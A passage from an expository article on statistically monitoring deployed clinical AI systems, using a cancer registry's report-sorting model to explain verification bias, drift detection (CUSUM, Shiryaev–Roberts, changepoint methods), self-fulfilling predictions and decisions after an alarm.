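|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans only | 100% | 0% |
| Flagged scans and 5% of the others, unweighted | 99% | 52% |
| The same scans, weighted | 80% | 96% |

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) reports errors in the same directions for algorithms that search patients' records. Ignoring that records were checked at different rates raised estimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points and lowered estimated specificity by 38.

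Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. There is a 13% chance that the 470 unflagged scans will contain no missed cancers, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 100%. If they contain five, the estimate is 62%. An auditor who cares about missed disease therefore has to spend much of the reviewers' time on scans that are almost all normal.

High overall agreement cannot replace this work. In a hypothetical example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, an AI judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 clinical notes, and the judge passes five notes that the clinicians consider unsafe. The judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five.

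### When the reference standard is wrong

A trial that counts deaths has an endpoint few people dispute. An audit's reference standard is usually somebody's reading, and its errors become errors in the system's score. Reviewers who misread 20 of 1,000 reports make a perfect system look 98% accurate, because it disagrees with them on exactly those 20. More generally, if the system is right with probability a and the reviewers with probability r, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a share

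a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

of reports that need a yes or no answer.

Without a second expert, an error of this size would make a system with 98% accuracy appear to have about 96%, and the monthly protocol's alarm at seven errors would go off in more than one month in five, instead of one in 70. A second expert who settles disagreements, and who also errs independently on 2% of reports, would reduce the errors wrongly counted against a perfect system from 20 per 1,000 to fewer than one. The improvement will be smaller in practice because experts tend to misjudge the same difficult reports.

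Errors that the system shares with the reference standard instead make the system look more accurate than it is. Kentucky's labels came from a single specialist who sorted reports quickly and kept anything that might be a cancer. Hands and colleagues had two other specialists read 600 reports in full without seeing those labels, and a third settled their disagreements. One of the two judged 247 reports reportable and the other 219. The final decisions overturned 62 of the 300 "reportable" labels but only one of the 300 "non-reportable" ones. The new model, trained on labels of the same kind, had called 61 of those 62 reports reportable. Those 61 errors count as correct answers when the model is scored against the quick labels.

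Time limits probably contribute to such errors. The Kentucky test reports averaged 351 words, so a reviewer given one minute per report, as in British Columbia, would have to read that many words and reach a decision within the minute.

Sometimes experts differ because the question has no settled answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The AI auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgement counted as correct. A third reader can settle a disagreement about whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care, because that is a question of fact. If experts disagree about whether a note is complete enough, there may be no correct answer, and it is then fairer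 to test whether the system stays within the range of their opinions.

Reviewers also have to form their opinion before they see the system's. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A hospital cannot safely save time by using another language model as the reviewer. In an evaluation of advice on children's care, when AI judges were asked for a pass-or-fail verdict, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

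No reader can determine the outcome when a risk score is calculated, because it has not happened yet. An auditor of a model that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days must wait 30 days, much as trialists wait for late outcomes. Staff may act on the prediction in the meantime.

### Accuracy and benefit

A drug trial can estimate a treatment's effect on patients because random assignment creates a comparable group that doesn't receive it. An accuracy audit has no such group, so it can show that a system's answers are right but not that they help anyone.

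An audit and a randomised trial can rank the same two alerts differently. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and a choice of two alerts. The first identifies 90 of the patients, but doctors have already recognised 85 of those. The second identifies only 60, including 15 whom the doctors would have missed. If early treatment saves one in five of the newly recognised patients, the first alert saves one life and the second saves three. An audit of sensitivity would rank the first alert higher, while a randomised trial with deaths as its endpoint would rank the second higher.

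Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should treat clinical AI as an intervention and judge it by its effect on patients, but most published monitoring methods do not do this. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 sources in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* and found that 27 described measures of accuracy such as sensitivity, usually with little justification. They suggest that monitoring patients' outcomes may sometimes be better than monitoring agreement with a doubtful reference standard.

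Outcomes are hard to interpret without randomisation. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that outcomes may improve because of the season or a change in practice, and may fail to improve because doctors ignore an accurate system or have no effective treatment to offer. Accuracy is a reasonable target for the registry's sorting task, since the job is to record the right tumours and the model's answer cannot change what the tumour is.

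### Advice that changes the outcome

A risk score can change the event it predicts. Suppose a readmission model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, half of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would return to hospital. Doctors book an early follow-up appointment for every flagged patient, which prevents half of their readmissions.

| | No extra care | Follow-up for flagged patients |
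|---|---|---|
| Readmitted, flagged | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Readmitted, not flagged | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of warnings that come true | 50% | 25% |
| Share of readmissions the model flagged | 71% | 56% |

The model is as good as before and has prevented 50 readmissions, but an auditor who compared its predictions with what happened would conclude that it had become less accurate. Ansari and colleagues showed how large this error can be by altering the outcomes in data from a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They measured the chance that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, which is 0.5 for guesswork. The true figure was 0.86, but the apparent figure fell to 0.24 as they increased the share of flagged patients who received effective treatment. The model seemed worse than guessing because the events that remained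 were mostly those it had failed to predict.

Doctors' decisions can also make a harmful model look good. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, and doctors therefore withhold a demanding treatment. If 60 would have died with the treatment and 80 die without it, the 20 extra deaths raise the share of correct predictions from 60% to 80%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that such models exist, and that after deployment they can still distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also shows that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing.

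### Monitoring when outcomes are altered

One early remedy was to ignore the treated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. The untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risks, so a model's average accuracy among them is misleading. But an auditor can check outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, for example whether 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. This works if, among patients with the same prediction, whom doctors treat is unrelated to who would have had the event. It also works if the choice of whom to treat is biased, as long as the bias stays constant, because the method detects only changes.

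In simulations, doctors' heavy reliance on the model could delay an alarm. If they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and risk changed most among those patients, too few were left untreated to detect the change quickly. A Bayesian version performed similarly with well-chosen priors, but it took hours to run instead of seconds. It also lost more power when its assumption of a single change was wrong.

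Feng and colleagues then applied their method to past records from a San Francisco hospital to simulate monitoring a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The simulated monitoring began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. The evidence had started to build in May, after the pandemic changed which patients had surgery and the department changed its use of anti-nausea drugs.

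In their next study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared ways of monitoring a readmission model. They simulated a rise in patients' true risk and tested three monitoring targets: the share of predictions that come true, the same share within subgroups, and whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group. They tested each target both with doctors free to choose who received follow-up and with follow-up partly randomised.

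A naive method that ignored the effect of treatment raised an alarm fastest when risk rose for everyone, but was among the slowest in some other cases. It was fast largely because the share of correct warnings had already dropped on deployment. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful, though its results are harder to explain to a hospital than a share of correct warnings. Randomisation helped less than one might expect, because it sped up detection when risk had changed for patients who received follow-up but slowed it when risk had changed for those who did not, as it left fewer of them to observe.

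Both studies tell an auditor whether performance has changed but not what it now is. Ansari and colleagues offer a correction that estimates the level. The share of warnings that would have come true without the model's influence is

observed share − C / A,

where A is the proportion of patients flagged and C is the change in the overall event rate that the model caused. In the readmission example, the overall rate fell from 14% to 9%, so C is −5 points. With 20% of patients flagged, the corrected share is 25% + 25%, or 50%, which is right.

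The hospital never observes the 14%, so it has to work out C from how many extra patients received follow-up and how much each appointment reduced the risk. If it believed an appointment cut the risk by 15 points instead of 25, it would calculate a share of 40% and might start looking for a fault in a sound model. The correction performed well in simulations, where Ansari and colleagues knew the true effect of treatment. A hospital has to estimate that effect, and its estimate depends on the untestable assumption that no unmeasured difference between treated and untreated patients affects the outcome.

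A hospital could avoid the assumption by hiding the model's output for some patients at random, which would amount to a permanent trial. In the readmission example, measuring the share of correct warnings to within about 10 percentage points would take about 100 flagged patients whose doctors never saw the warning. About 25 of them would return to hospital when an appointment could have prevented it. Some hospitals might accept that for readmissions, but hiding warnings would be much harder to justify for a sepsis system such as TREWS, which, according to Feng and colleagues, reduced deaths in hospital.

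## What if performance changes while the evidence accumulates?

An auditor who adds up twelve monthly batches assumes the system was equally accurate in all of them. If accuracy falls during the year, the better early results make the decline harder to see in the total.

Suppose the system in the monthly protocol is 98% accurate for six months and 94% accurate for the next six. Reviewers check 126 reportable tumours a month, so they can expect about 15 errors in the first six months and 45 in the second. The total is 60 errors in 1,512 tumours, or 4.0%, the most the 96% performance floor allows. With a uniform prior, the pooled posterior gives a 51% probability that accuracy is below the floor, even though accuracy has been below it for six months. Data from the last six months alone give a probability of more than 99%.

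The beta posterior comes from a likelihood with a single p, so the order of the results doesn't affect it. It describes the system's average accuracy over the year, but the registry needs its current accuracy. The longer the system has performed well, the longer the pooled error rate takes to reflect a decline. If the error rate is 2% for three years and then rises to 6%, the pooled rate would take another three years to reach 4%.

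Some purpose-built monitoring methods also pool. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test whether the average error rate since launch has risen above its original level by more than a set tolerance. With an original rate of 2% and a tolerance of 2 points, the average in the example stays within the limit for the whole year. Their main contribution is to make expert readings go further. A second model labels many records that no expert has read, and a small expert-read sample corrects its mistakes:

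estimated error rate = A + (B − C),

where A is the error rate on the unread records according to the second model, and B and C are the rates on the expert-read records according to the experts and the second model. The estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, and a good one makes it more precise. Auditors could use the same correction without pooling the months.

### Three kinds of drift

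Dolin and colleagues divide drift into three kinds.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the records, while the right answer for any given record stays the same. For example, a hospital might use a sepsis model on much older patients than those in its training data.
- **Label shift** is a change in how common each answer is, while the records that go with each answer look the same as before. Flu does this every winter.
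- **Concept drift** is a change in the right answer for the same record. A new variant of a virus can make a familiar set of symptoms more or less dangerous.

Real changes often combine these types of shift. Dolin and colleagues list a new laboratory test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, under covariate shift, but if the same reading now indicates a different risk, the correct prediction for that reading has changed too.

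Label shift can change overall accuracy even if the system reads each type of report as well as before. Suppose the registry's system is right on 98% of reportable tumours and 92% of the others. If the reportable share of flagged reports falls from 70% to 50%, overall accuracy falls from 96.2% to 95.0%. The monthly protocol avoids this because it measures accuracy on reportable tumours only, but concept drift could still affect it. If the registry's rules changed so that a skin cancer became reportable, the system would be wrong about that cancer from the next day, and only a reviewer who knew the new rule would notice.

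Software can look for covariate shift without any expert reading by comparing recent records with older ones. *AEGIS* tested this on patients from two hospitals. With 25 patients in each batch, the drift score ranked a batch from the second hospital above one from the first 82% of the time, and with 100 or more it always did. At the lower of two alarm thresholds, the score raised no false alarms and caught every batch of 500 or more from the second hospital. Detection rates vary widely by method, though. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) added artificial drift to the data and found that one common test caught up to 90% of the days with drift, while another caught almost none at its default settings.

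Even a good detector of this kind only detects changes in the records, which may or may not affect accuracy. Andersen and colleagues call the relation between the two highly unpredictable. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives a simulated mental-health example in which the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, yet none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. Input checks can therefore prompt an extra audit, but they can't replace expert readings.

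### When the model itself changes

A new version of the model may make the old evidence irrelevant. Suppose the old version made 20 errors on 1,008 tumours over eight months, and its replacement makes 9 errors in its first batch of 126. The pooled error rate is 2.6%, well within the limit, but the new batch alone gives a 97% probability that the new version's accuracy is below the floor.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that departments assess the impact of any change to the scanner, staining, workflow, software or model, and revalidate the system where necessary. *dashi* (2026), a software tool for studying shifts in data, advises marking an abrupt shift as a boundary between dataset versions, because estimates that combine data from before and after the shift can be misleading.

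Starting over is wasteful when the change is small. The registry could first run both versions on 1,000 recent reports. If they give the same answer on 997, their accuracy on those reports can differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the old evidence is still useful. This check needs no expert readings, but it doesn't cover kinds of report missing from the sample.

The hospital also has to know that a change has happened. *From model failure to system harm* notes that records of software updates and of safety problems are often poorly linked. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes one remedy, a system that logs the model version with every output, so an auditor can start a new count on the day the version changes. Other changes, such as a new case mix or a laboratory's new template, may have no recorded date, so the auditor has to infer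 them from the errors.

### From a verdict to surveillance

A trial is designed to answer one question and then end, so its designers can limit the total chance of a false success. Surveillance has no planned end, so even a rule with a 1.5% chance of a false alarm each month will almost certainly produce one eventually.

Designers of surveillance therefore use average run length, the expected time until an alarm. This should be long while the AI system is sound. A 1.5% monthly false-alarm rate gives an average of 1/0.015, or about 67 months, although half of first false alarms would come within 46 months because a few very long waits raise the average. After accuracy has fallen, the run length should be short, and it is then usually called the detection delay.

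Any rule can detect a change sooner if it is allowed more false alarms, so it is fair to compare delays only between rules that run for a similar time before a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which monitors language models for invented statements, adjusts every detector to the same false-alarm run length before comparing delays.

### Adding up the excess

The single-month alarm rules described earlier forget each batch once they have judged it. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, remembers bad months and forgets good ones. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Dolin and colleagues give the formula

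Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k),

where xₜ is the number of errors in month t, μ₀ is the number expected from a sound system, and k is an allowance for ordinary bad luck. An alarm follows when S reaches a threshold, h.

For the registry, μ₀ is about 2.5. If k is 1.5, the auditor adds each month's errors to the running total, subtracts 4, and resets the total to 0 if it becomes negative. Suppose h is 5 and the monthly errors are 2, 3, 2, 4, 1 and 3, then 7, 8, 7, 9, 6 and 8 after accuracy falls to 94%.

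| Month | Errors | CUSUM | Errors so far | Pooled probability that accuracy is below 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 15 of 756 | under 1% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 22 of 882 | 1% |
| 8 | 8 | 7 (alarm) | 30 of 1,008 | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 15 | 46 of 1,260 | 29% |
| 12 | 8 | 21 | 60 of 1,512 | 51% |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in the second bad month, when the pooled posterior still gives a 95% probability that the system is good enough.

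That is only one invented sequence, so the next table gives exact averages, calculated from the binomial probabilities. The CUSUM's delays are calculated assuming that it is at 0 when accuracy falls.

| Alarm rule | Months between false alarms at 98% accuracy | Delay after a fall to 96% | Delay after a fall to 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 errors in one month | 73 | 4.2 months | 1.6 months |
| 8 errors in one month | 250 | 7.5 months | 2.1 months |
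| 9 errors in one month | 968 | 15 months | 2.9 months |
| CUSUM with h = 5 | 313 | 4.9 months | 2.0 months |

The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the eight-error rule and detects the smaller fall more than two months sooner. For larger falls, its speed advantage almost disappears because one bad month is enough to trigger either rule.

The run length depends heavily on the assumed normal accuracy. If the system's normal accuracy is 97%, still above the floor, the same CUSUM raises an alarm about every 17 months. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) found a similar sensitivity when using CUSUMs to monitor gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients across 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the simulated cohort than on the disease. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one cohort does not transfer to another, so a hospital should be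 wary of using a threshold tuned elsewhere.

A CUSUM also can't show what has changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using one to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge that checks another system's output. They point out that a rise in disagreement could come from a change in the judge, the system it checks or the mix of cases.

### Placing a new bet every month

The e-processes described earlier cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is useful for surveillance with no end date. But a bettor who has bet on failure since launch loses money while the system performs well, and has to win it back before an alarm is possible.

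Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is 6% and not 2%. Each error multiplies their wealth by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or 0.96. In a month with x errors, their wealth is therefore multiplied by

Lₜ = 3^x × (0.94/0.98)^(126−x).

With the sequence of errors above, the bettor has less than a ten-thousandth of a cent after six months, and doesn't reach $40 until month 12.

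The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s, solves this by giving the bettor a fresh $1 every month. The total wealth is

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Lₜ.

In the example it stays below $1 for six months, then reaches $18 in month 7 and $906 in month 8. If the registry sets the alarm at $300, the average run length of a sound system is at least 300 months. This is because fair bets make no profit on average, so the expected total after t months is the t dollars put in, and a bettor who waits for $300 must wait at least 300 months on average. The registry gives up the lifetime cap on false alarms but gets its alarm four months earlier.

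### The probability that a change has happened

Bayesian changepoint detection adds a prior on when the system will change. In its simplest form, accuracy is either 98% or 94%, and there is a probability H each month that it falls from the first to the second. If Oₜ is the odds that it has already fallen, then

Oₜ = Lₜ × (Oₜ₋₁ + H) / (1 − H).

If H is 1/60, meaning that performance falls once every five years on average, the probability that it has fallen stays below 1% through month 6, then rises to 23% in month 7 and 94% in month 8. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the limit of this method when the odds are divided by H and H approaches zero.

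Fuller versions do not assume the new accuracy in advance. They assign a probability to every possible date of the last change and, for each date, use a separate beta distribution for accuracy based on the results since then. They can therefore estimate current accuracy as well as raise an alarm.

Dolin and colleagues object that the method relies on well-calibrated priors, which hospitals rarely have. In this example, the prior matters only moderately. If the registry's value for H were ten times too low, the probability in month 8 would be about 60% instead of 94%, but it would pass 95% a month later. They also object that the method estimates when performance changed but not for which patients or why, and this objection is harder to answer.

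### Discounting old results

An auditor can also let old results fade. Each month, the auditor multiplies the previous totals by a fraction λ before adding the new batch:

Eₜ = λ × Eₜ₋₁ + xₜ and Nₜ = λ × Nₜ₋₁ + 126.

With a uniform prior, the posterior for the error rate is then Beta(1+E, 1+N−E). This method reapplies the power prior every month. Factories have long used a similar calculation, the exponentially weighted moving average.

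With λ at 0.8, the probability that accuracy is below the floor is 43% in month 8 and 93% at the end of the year, compared with 5% and 51% when all results count equally. This method is slower than the CUSUM, but it gives the registry a current estimate of accuracy and requires no assumption about how far accuracy might fall.

This makes the estimate less precise, because N can never exceed 126/(1−λ), or 630 reports. If the system stays 98% accurate, the estimate remains uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way, however long the audit runs. Pooling three years of results would reduce that to 0.4 points. A λ closer to 1 makes the estimate more precise but slower to respond.

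### Correcting the model as results arrive

Earlier work on drift explored a different use of Bayes' rule, in which the statistician adjusts the model's predictions continually instead of waiting for an alarm. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, passed a model's score through the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ₀ − θ₁ × score))

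and updated θ₀ and θ₁ after each outcome. One version assumed that the right values never change, so it pooled all the data. The other assumed that they shift with probability α at each step, much like a changepoint prior.

They tried both on 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicts diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Diagnosis rates fell over the period, so the original model overestimated the risk. On an index of calibration error where 0 is perfect, the original model scored 1.53, the pooled version 0.69 and the changing version 0.45. Updating the model barely improved its ability to rank patients by risk.

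In simulations the two versions usually performed about equally well, and Feng and colleagues considered the simpler one sufficient in most settings. Their mathematical guarantee limits how much worse the corrected model can be than the original on average, but the corrected model may still be worse for a while. Continual correction also makes auditing harder. Dolin and colleagues warn that constant updates create a moving target, and an auditor with 126 results a month can hardly treat every update as a new version.

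### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with hypothesis tests that have stated error rates. An auditor would first test whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are performance before and after deployment. A second version tests M₁ against a fixed minimum, like the registry's floor. They argue that regulators can check and reproduce such tests more easily than a continually learning model or a Bayesian monitor.

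Dolin and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiments, and its basic tests compare two fixed periods. An auditor who repeated these tests every month would raise the overall chance of a false alarm with each look. They mention sequential methods as an extension, but they class CUSUM charts as heuristics rather than tests. That seems too harsh, since an auditor who knows the normal error rate can calculate a CUSUM's exact run length. They are right to demand stated error rates, but in surveillance the run length is the appropriate measure to state.

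*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequential test designed to ignore harmless changes. For each new record, the method measures the model's prediction error and ranks it among the errors for earlier records. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the method can bet against that assumption as an e-process does. When the mix of records shifts mildly, the method reweights the earlier records to resemble the new ones before ranking. A second test checks only the inputs for change. If the main test detects a change and the second does not, concept drift is the likelier cause.

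The experiments compared this with older methods that track the error rate directly. The figures are the average number of records between a harmful change and the alarm. The first two methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the last two averaged 20,000 records before a false alarm.

| Data | *WATCH*, lifetime limit | Older method, lifetime limit | *WATCH* with Shiryaev–Roberts | Older method, run length |
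|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending survey | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the lifetime limit, *WATCH* was at least three times as fast. It was just as fast without the reweighting, so the speed came from betting on ranks. But when Prinster and colleagues shifted the survey data towards cases that the model handled well, the reweighting prevented the unnecessary alarms that the unweighted method raised.

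A theorem in the first four versions of the paper was wrong because it omitted the assumption that future records do not depend on the order of past ones. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem covers the method used in the experiments, so those results are still valid.

Real data can violate such assumptions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors designed to control run length raised alarms in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tested. The study recommends counting a monitor's alarms on clean data before trusting its guarantee. A hospital could do this with past records from a period when it knows the system worked well.

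### Tests with hospital data

Most comparisons of detectors still use simulated data. In one, *What Changed?* (2026), an e-process raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. Two standard detectors raised false alarms at every setting tried. Of the 39 sources that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, only nine reported monitoring methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic.

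Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial AI systems on 898 past chest X-rays from a British hospital trust. For each type of finding, they used a CUSUM chart, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect whether the odds of a positive output had doubled or halved. They used 5,000 simulated runs to set the thresholds so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

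The charts signalled drift for three findings in one system and one in the other. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that these signals may have been due to chance, because they did not adjust for running many charts. With 20 findings per system and a chart for each direction, there would be 80 charts and about four false alarms. They also had no reference standard, so the charts could show a change in what the systems reported but not in how often the systems were right. Several of the authors work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The study did show that a hospital can run such charts automatically, with results on a dashboard within about 20 seconds of receiving an image.

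A chart of accuracy can't be updated until the outcomes are known. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tested a detector that compared predictions with outcomes. With a one-week delay in outcomes, its alarms came several steps late. With a one-month delay, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended at about 34 days.

The registry's reviewers would cause a similar delay if they fell behind. If accuracy falls to 94%, the CUSUM needs two batches on average to raise the alarm, so if each batch comes back six weeks late, the alarm comes after about three and a half months. About 7,400 flagged reports a month describe reportable tumours, so by then the system would have wrongly removed about 1,000 more of them than at 98% accuracy.

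## What follows an alarm, and who acts on it?

A trial exposes nobody else to the experimental treatment once investigators stop enrolling patients, but an AI system goes on processing patients' records after auditors stop checking it. To protect those patients, somebody has to switch the system off, and other people then have to do its work.

This removes most of the reason to stop early when results are good. Stopping a trial early for success lets patients in the control arm switch to the better treatment and other doctors adopt it sooner, but passing a system early in an audit changes nothing for patients, because the system was already in use. Ending all monthly checks after a pass in month eight would save the registry's reviewers about 12 hours over the rest of the year. But if accuracy then fell to 94%, the system would wrongly remove about 1,200 more reportable reports by the end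 of the year than at 98%, and nobody would know. With monthly checks, a CUSUM would detect the fall after two months on average.

### Pausing a sound system or keeping a failing one

After an alarm, the two possible mistakes are stopping a sound system and keeping a failing one running. The registry's figures allow a rough estimate of the consequences of each, assuming that a sound system is 98% accurate on reportable tumours and a failing one is 94% accurate. Either system correctly removes about 2,900 non-reportable reports a month, which saves registrars 49 hours. A sound system also wrongly removes about 150 reportable reports a month, and a failing one about 445.

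The harm from losing a report is often small, because another report may reveal the same cancer. Suppose the registry would spend 12 minutes of a registrar's time to avoid losing one. The sound system's lost reports then count as 30 hours a month, so pausing it for a month gives a net loss of 49 − 30 = 19 hours. The failing system's lost reports count as 89 hours a month, so leaving it on for a month gives a net loss of 89 − 49 = 40 hours.

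If F is the cost of pausing a sound system, L the cost of keeping a failing one, and p the probability that the system is failing, the registry should pause it when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F. That is the same as

p > F / (F + L).

| Value of one lost report | Cost of pausing a sound system for a month | Cost of keeping a failing system for a month | Pause if the probability of failure is above |
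|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 29 hours | 11 hours | 73% |
| 12 minutes | 19 hours | 40 hours | 32% |
| 16 minutes | 9 hours | 70 hours | 11% |

In the earlier changepoint example, the probability that accuracy had fallen was 23% after month seven and 94% after month eight. A registry that valued a lost report at 16 minutes would pause the system after month seven, while one that valued it at 8 or 12 minutes would wait another month. If a lost report is valued at about 20 minutes, even a sound system does more harm than good. A registry that values a lost report at about 10 minutes breaks even at the 96% performance floor, so setting a floor also implicitly sets a value for a lost report.

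The calculation assumes that registrars lose no reports themselves and can find the extra hours, which is doubtful in a registry that had a two-year backlog. In other settings, a pause can lead to deaths. If a hospital switched off a sepsis alert that saves three of every 100 patients with sepsis, three more of every 100 would die while the hospital investigated a false alarm.

### Responses short of switching off

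Checking more records is often the best first response. Suppose the registry values a lost report at 12 minutes and the probability of failure is 32%. Pausing the system and continuing to use it then have the same expected loss, about 13 hours over the next month. If reviewers first read another batch with 126 reportable tumours, and the registry pauses the system only if they find five or more errors, the expected loss falls to about 3 hours, plus 3 hours to read the batch.

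| Response | What happens to the AI system | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| More sampling | Runs unchanged | The evidence is unclear |
| Investigation | Runs under closer monitoring | Errors have risen and nobody knows why |
| Restriction | Runs on some records only | The errors come from one group of records |
| Rollback | An earlier version replaces it | The errors began with an update |
| Suspension | Stops | The errors are serious and staff can take over |
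| Formal trial | Runs for randomly chosen patients | The system may not be helping patients |

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), a guide for British hospitals, the Royal College of Radiologists recommends several responses when an AI system and radiologists begin to disagree more often, or when the system's sensitivity falls. A department might monitor the system more closely, sample more cases or suspend it pending a review. In one of the guide's examples, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, and the department reviews the affected cases. The example gives no sample size. Assuming uniform priors, the probability that the true rate had risen would be about 93% with 100 cases in each audit, and a rise would be almost certain with 1,000 in each.

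The guide also shows why a department should look for the cause before choosing a remedy. At one breast-screening site, an upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of scans that an AI tool flagged, to nearly half. Setting a new cut-off for the new images returned the tool's results to normal. Rolling back the AI tool would not have helped, because only the images had changed.

The guide illustrates restriction with a hypothetical case. An AI tool moves urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but it was not designed for children. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours as a result. The department keeps using the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list.

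A formal trial is the slowest response, but it may be the only way to find out whether a system still helps patients. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, distinguish three activities:

- **Performance monitoring** tracks the model itself, including its accuracy, drift, fairness and the number of alerts it produces.
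- **Clinical impact monitoring** tracks whether the benefit seen at first appears to last, without a randomised comparison.
- **Evidence generation** estimates the system's effect on patients, using adaptive trials, trials run within ordinary care, or statistical methods for drawing causal conclusions without randomisation.

The review links these activities with an escalation protocol for deciding when a warning sign requires formal evidence, and a pathway that matches performance and impact signals to types of trial. The readmission model described earlier shows why the match matters. Performance monitoring would have suggested a fault, because successful follow-up appointments prevented some of the readmissions the model predicted. A trial that withheld some warnings at random could have revealed this benefit. But a trial takes months, and the hospital would have to decide how to use the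 system in the meantime.

### Restarting after a pause

A paused system needs to pass a test before it returns to use. Suppose the registry requires a 95% probability that accuracy is above 96%, starting from a uniform prior. With 126 reportable tumours, the system could make at most one error, and a repaired system with 98% accuracy would pass only 28% of the time. With 504 tumours, it could make up to 12 errors and would pass 79% of the time.

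Evidence is plentiful during a pause because registrars have to read every flagged report while the system is off. The registry can run the system in the background, hide its answers and compare them with the registrars' decisions, which radiologists call shadow mode. At about 7,400 reportable reports a month, collecting 504 would take about two working days. By contrast, a trial that stops enrolling gets further evidence only from patients who have already joined.

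### Who makes the decision

Many large drug trials have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who review the interim results and advise the sponsor whether to continue. Its members have no stake in the treatment's success, and the investigators usually do not see the results it reviews. But even an independent committee can't make up for a poor stopping rule. ASTIN, a trial of a stroke drug, continued long after its committee realised the drug would fail, because the protocol did not yet allow the trial to stop.

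The British Columbia registry audited its own system, and members of its team developed the models. They reported openly that the first model had failed, so self-audit can work. But people who have spent months building a system may be quick to blame an alarm on bad luck, or to choose the more flattering of two comparisons. A vendor has a further reason to do so, because an alarm in one hospital could lose it sales in others. Registries that use related models, such as those in British Columbia and in Newfoundland and Labrador, could reduce the problem cheaply by reviewing each other's error counts against rules agreed in advance.

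An audit needs less secrecy than a trial. Trial committees keep interim results confidential because doctors who knew them might stop enrolling patients or treat the arms differently. Doctors who rely on an AI system should know promptly if it is failing, so they can check its output more carefully. The only people who must not see the system's answers are the expert reviewers.

British law makes manufacturers responsible for surveillance of their products, while hospital departments monitor how well those products work locally. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to make one person responsible for monitoring and for reporting regularly to the clinical director. It also tells departments to report harmful incidents to the national regulator, whether or not the vendor does.

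Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, has urged hospitals to decide who has authority before they introduce a system. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between the decisions to override the system immediately, suspend it across a unit, and bring it back. Schabacker also doubts that a clinician's quick glance at each X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often such glances catch serious errors.

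### Decision rules for changing the model

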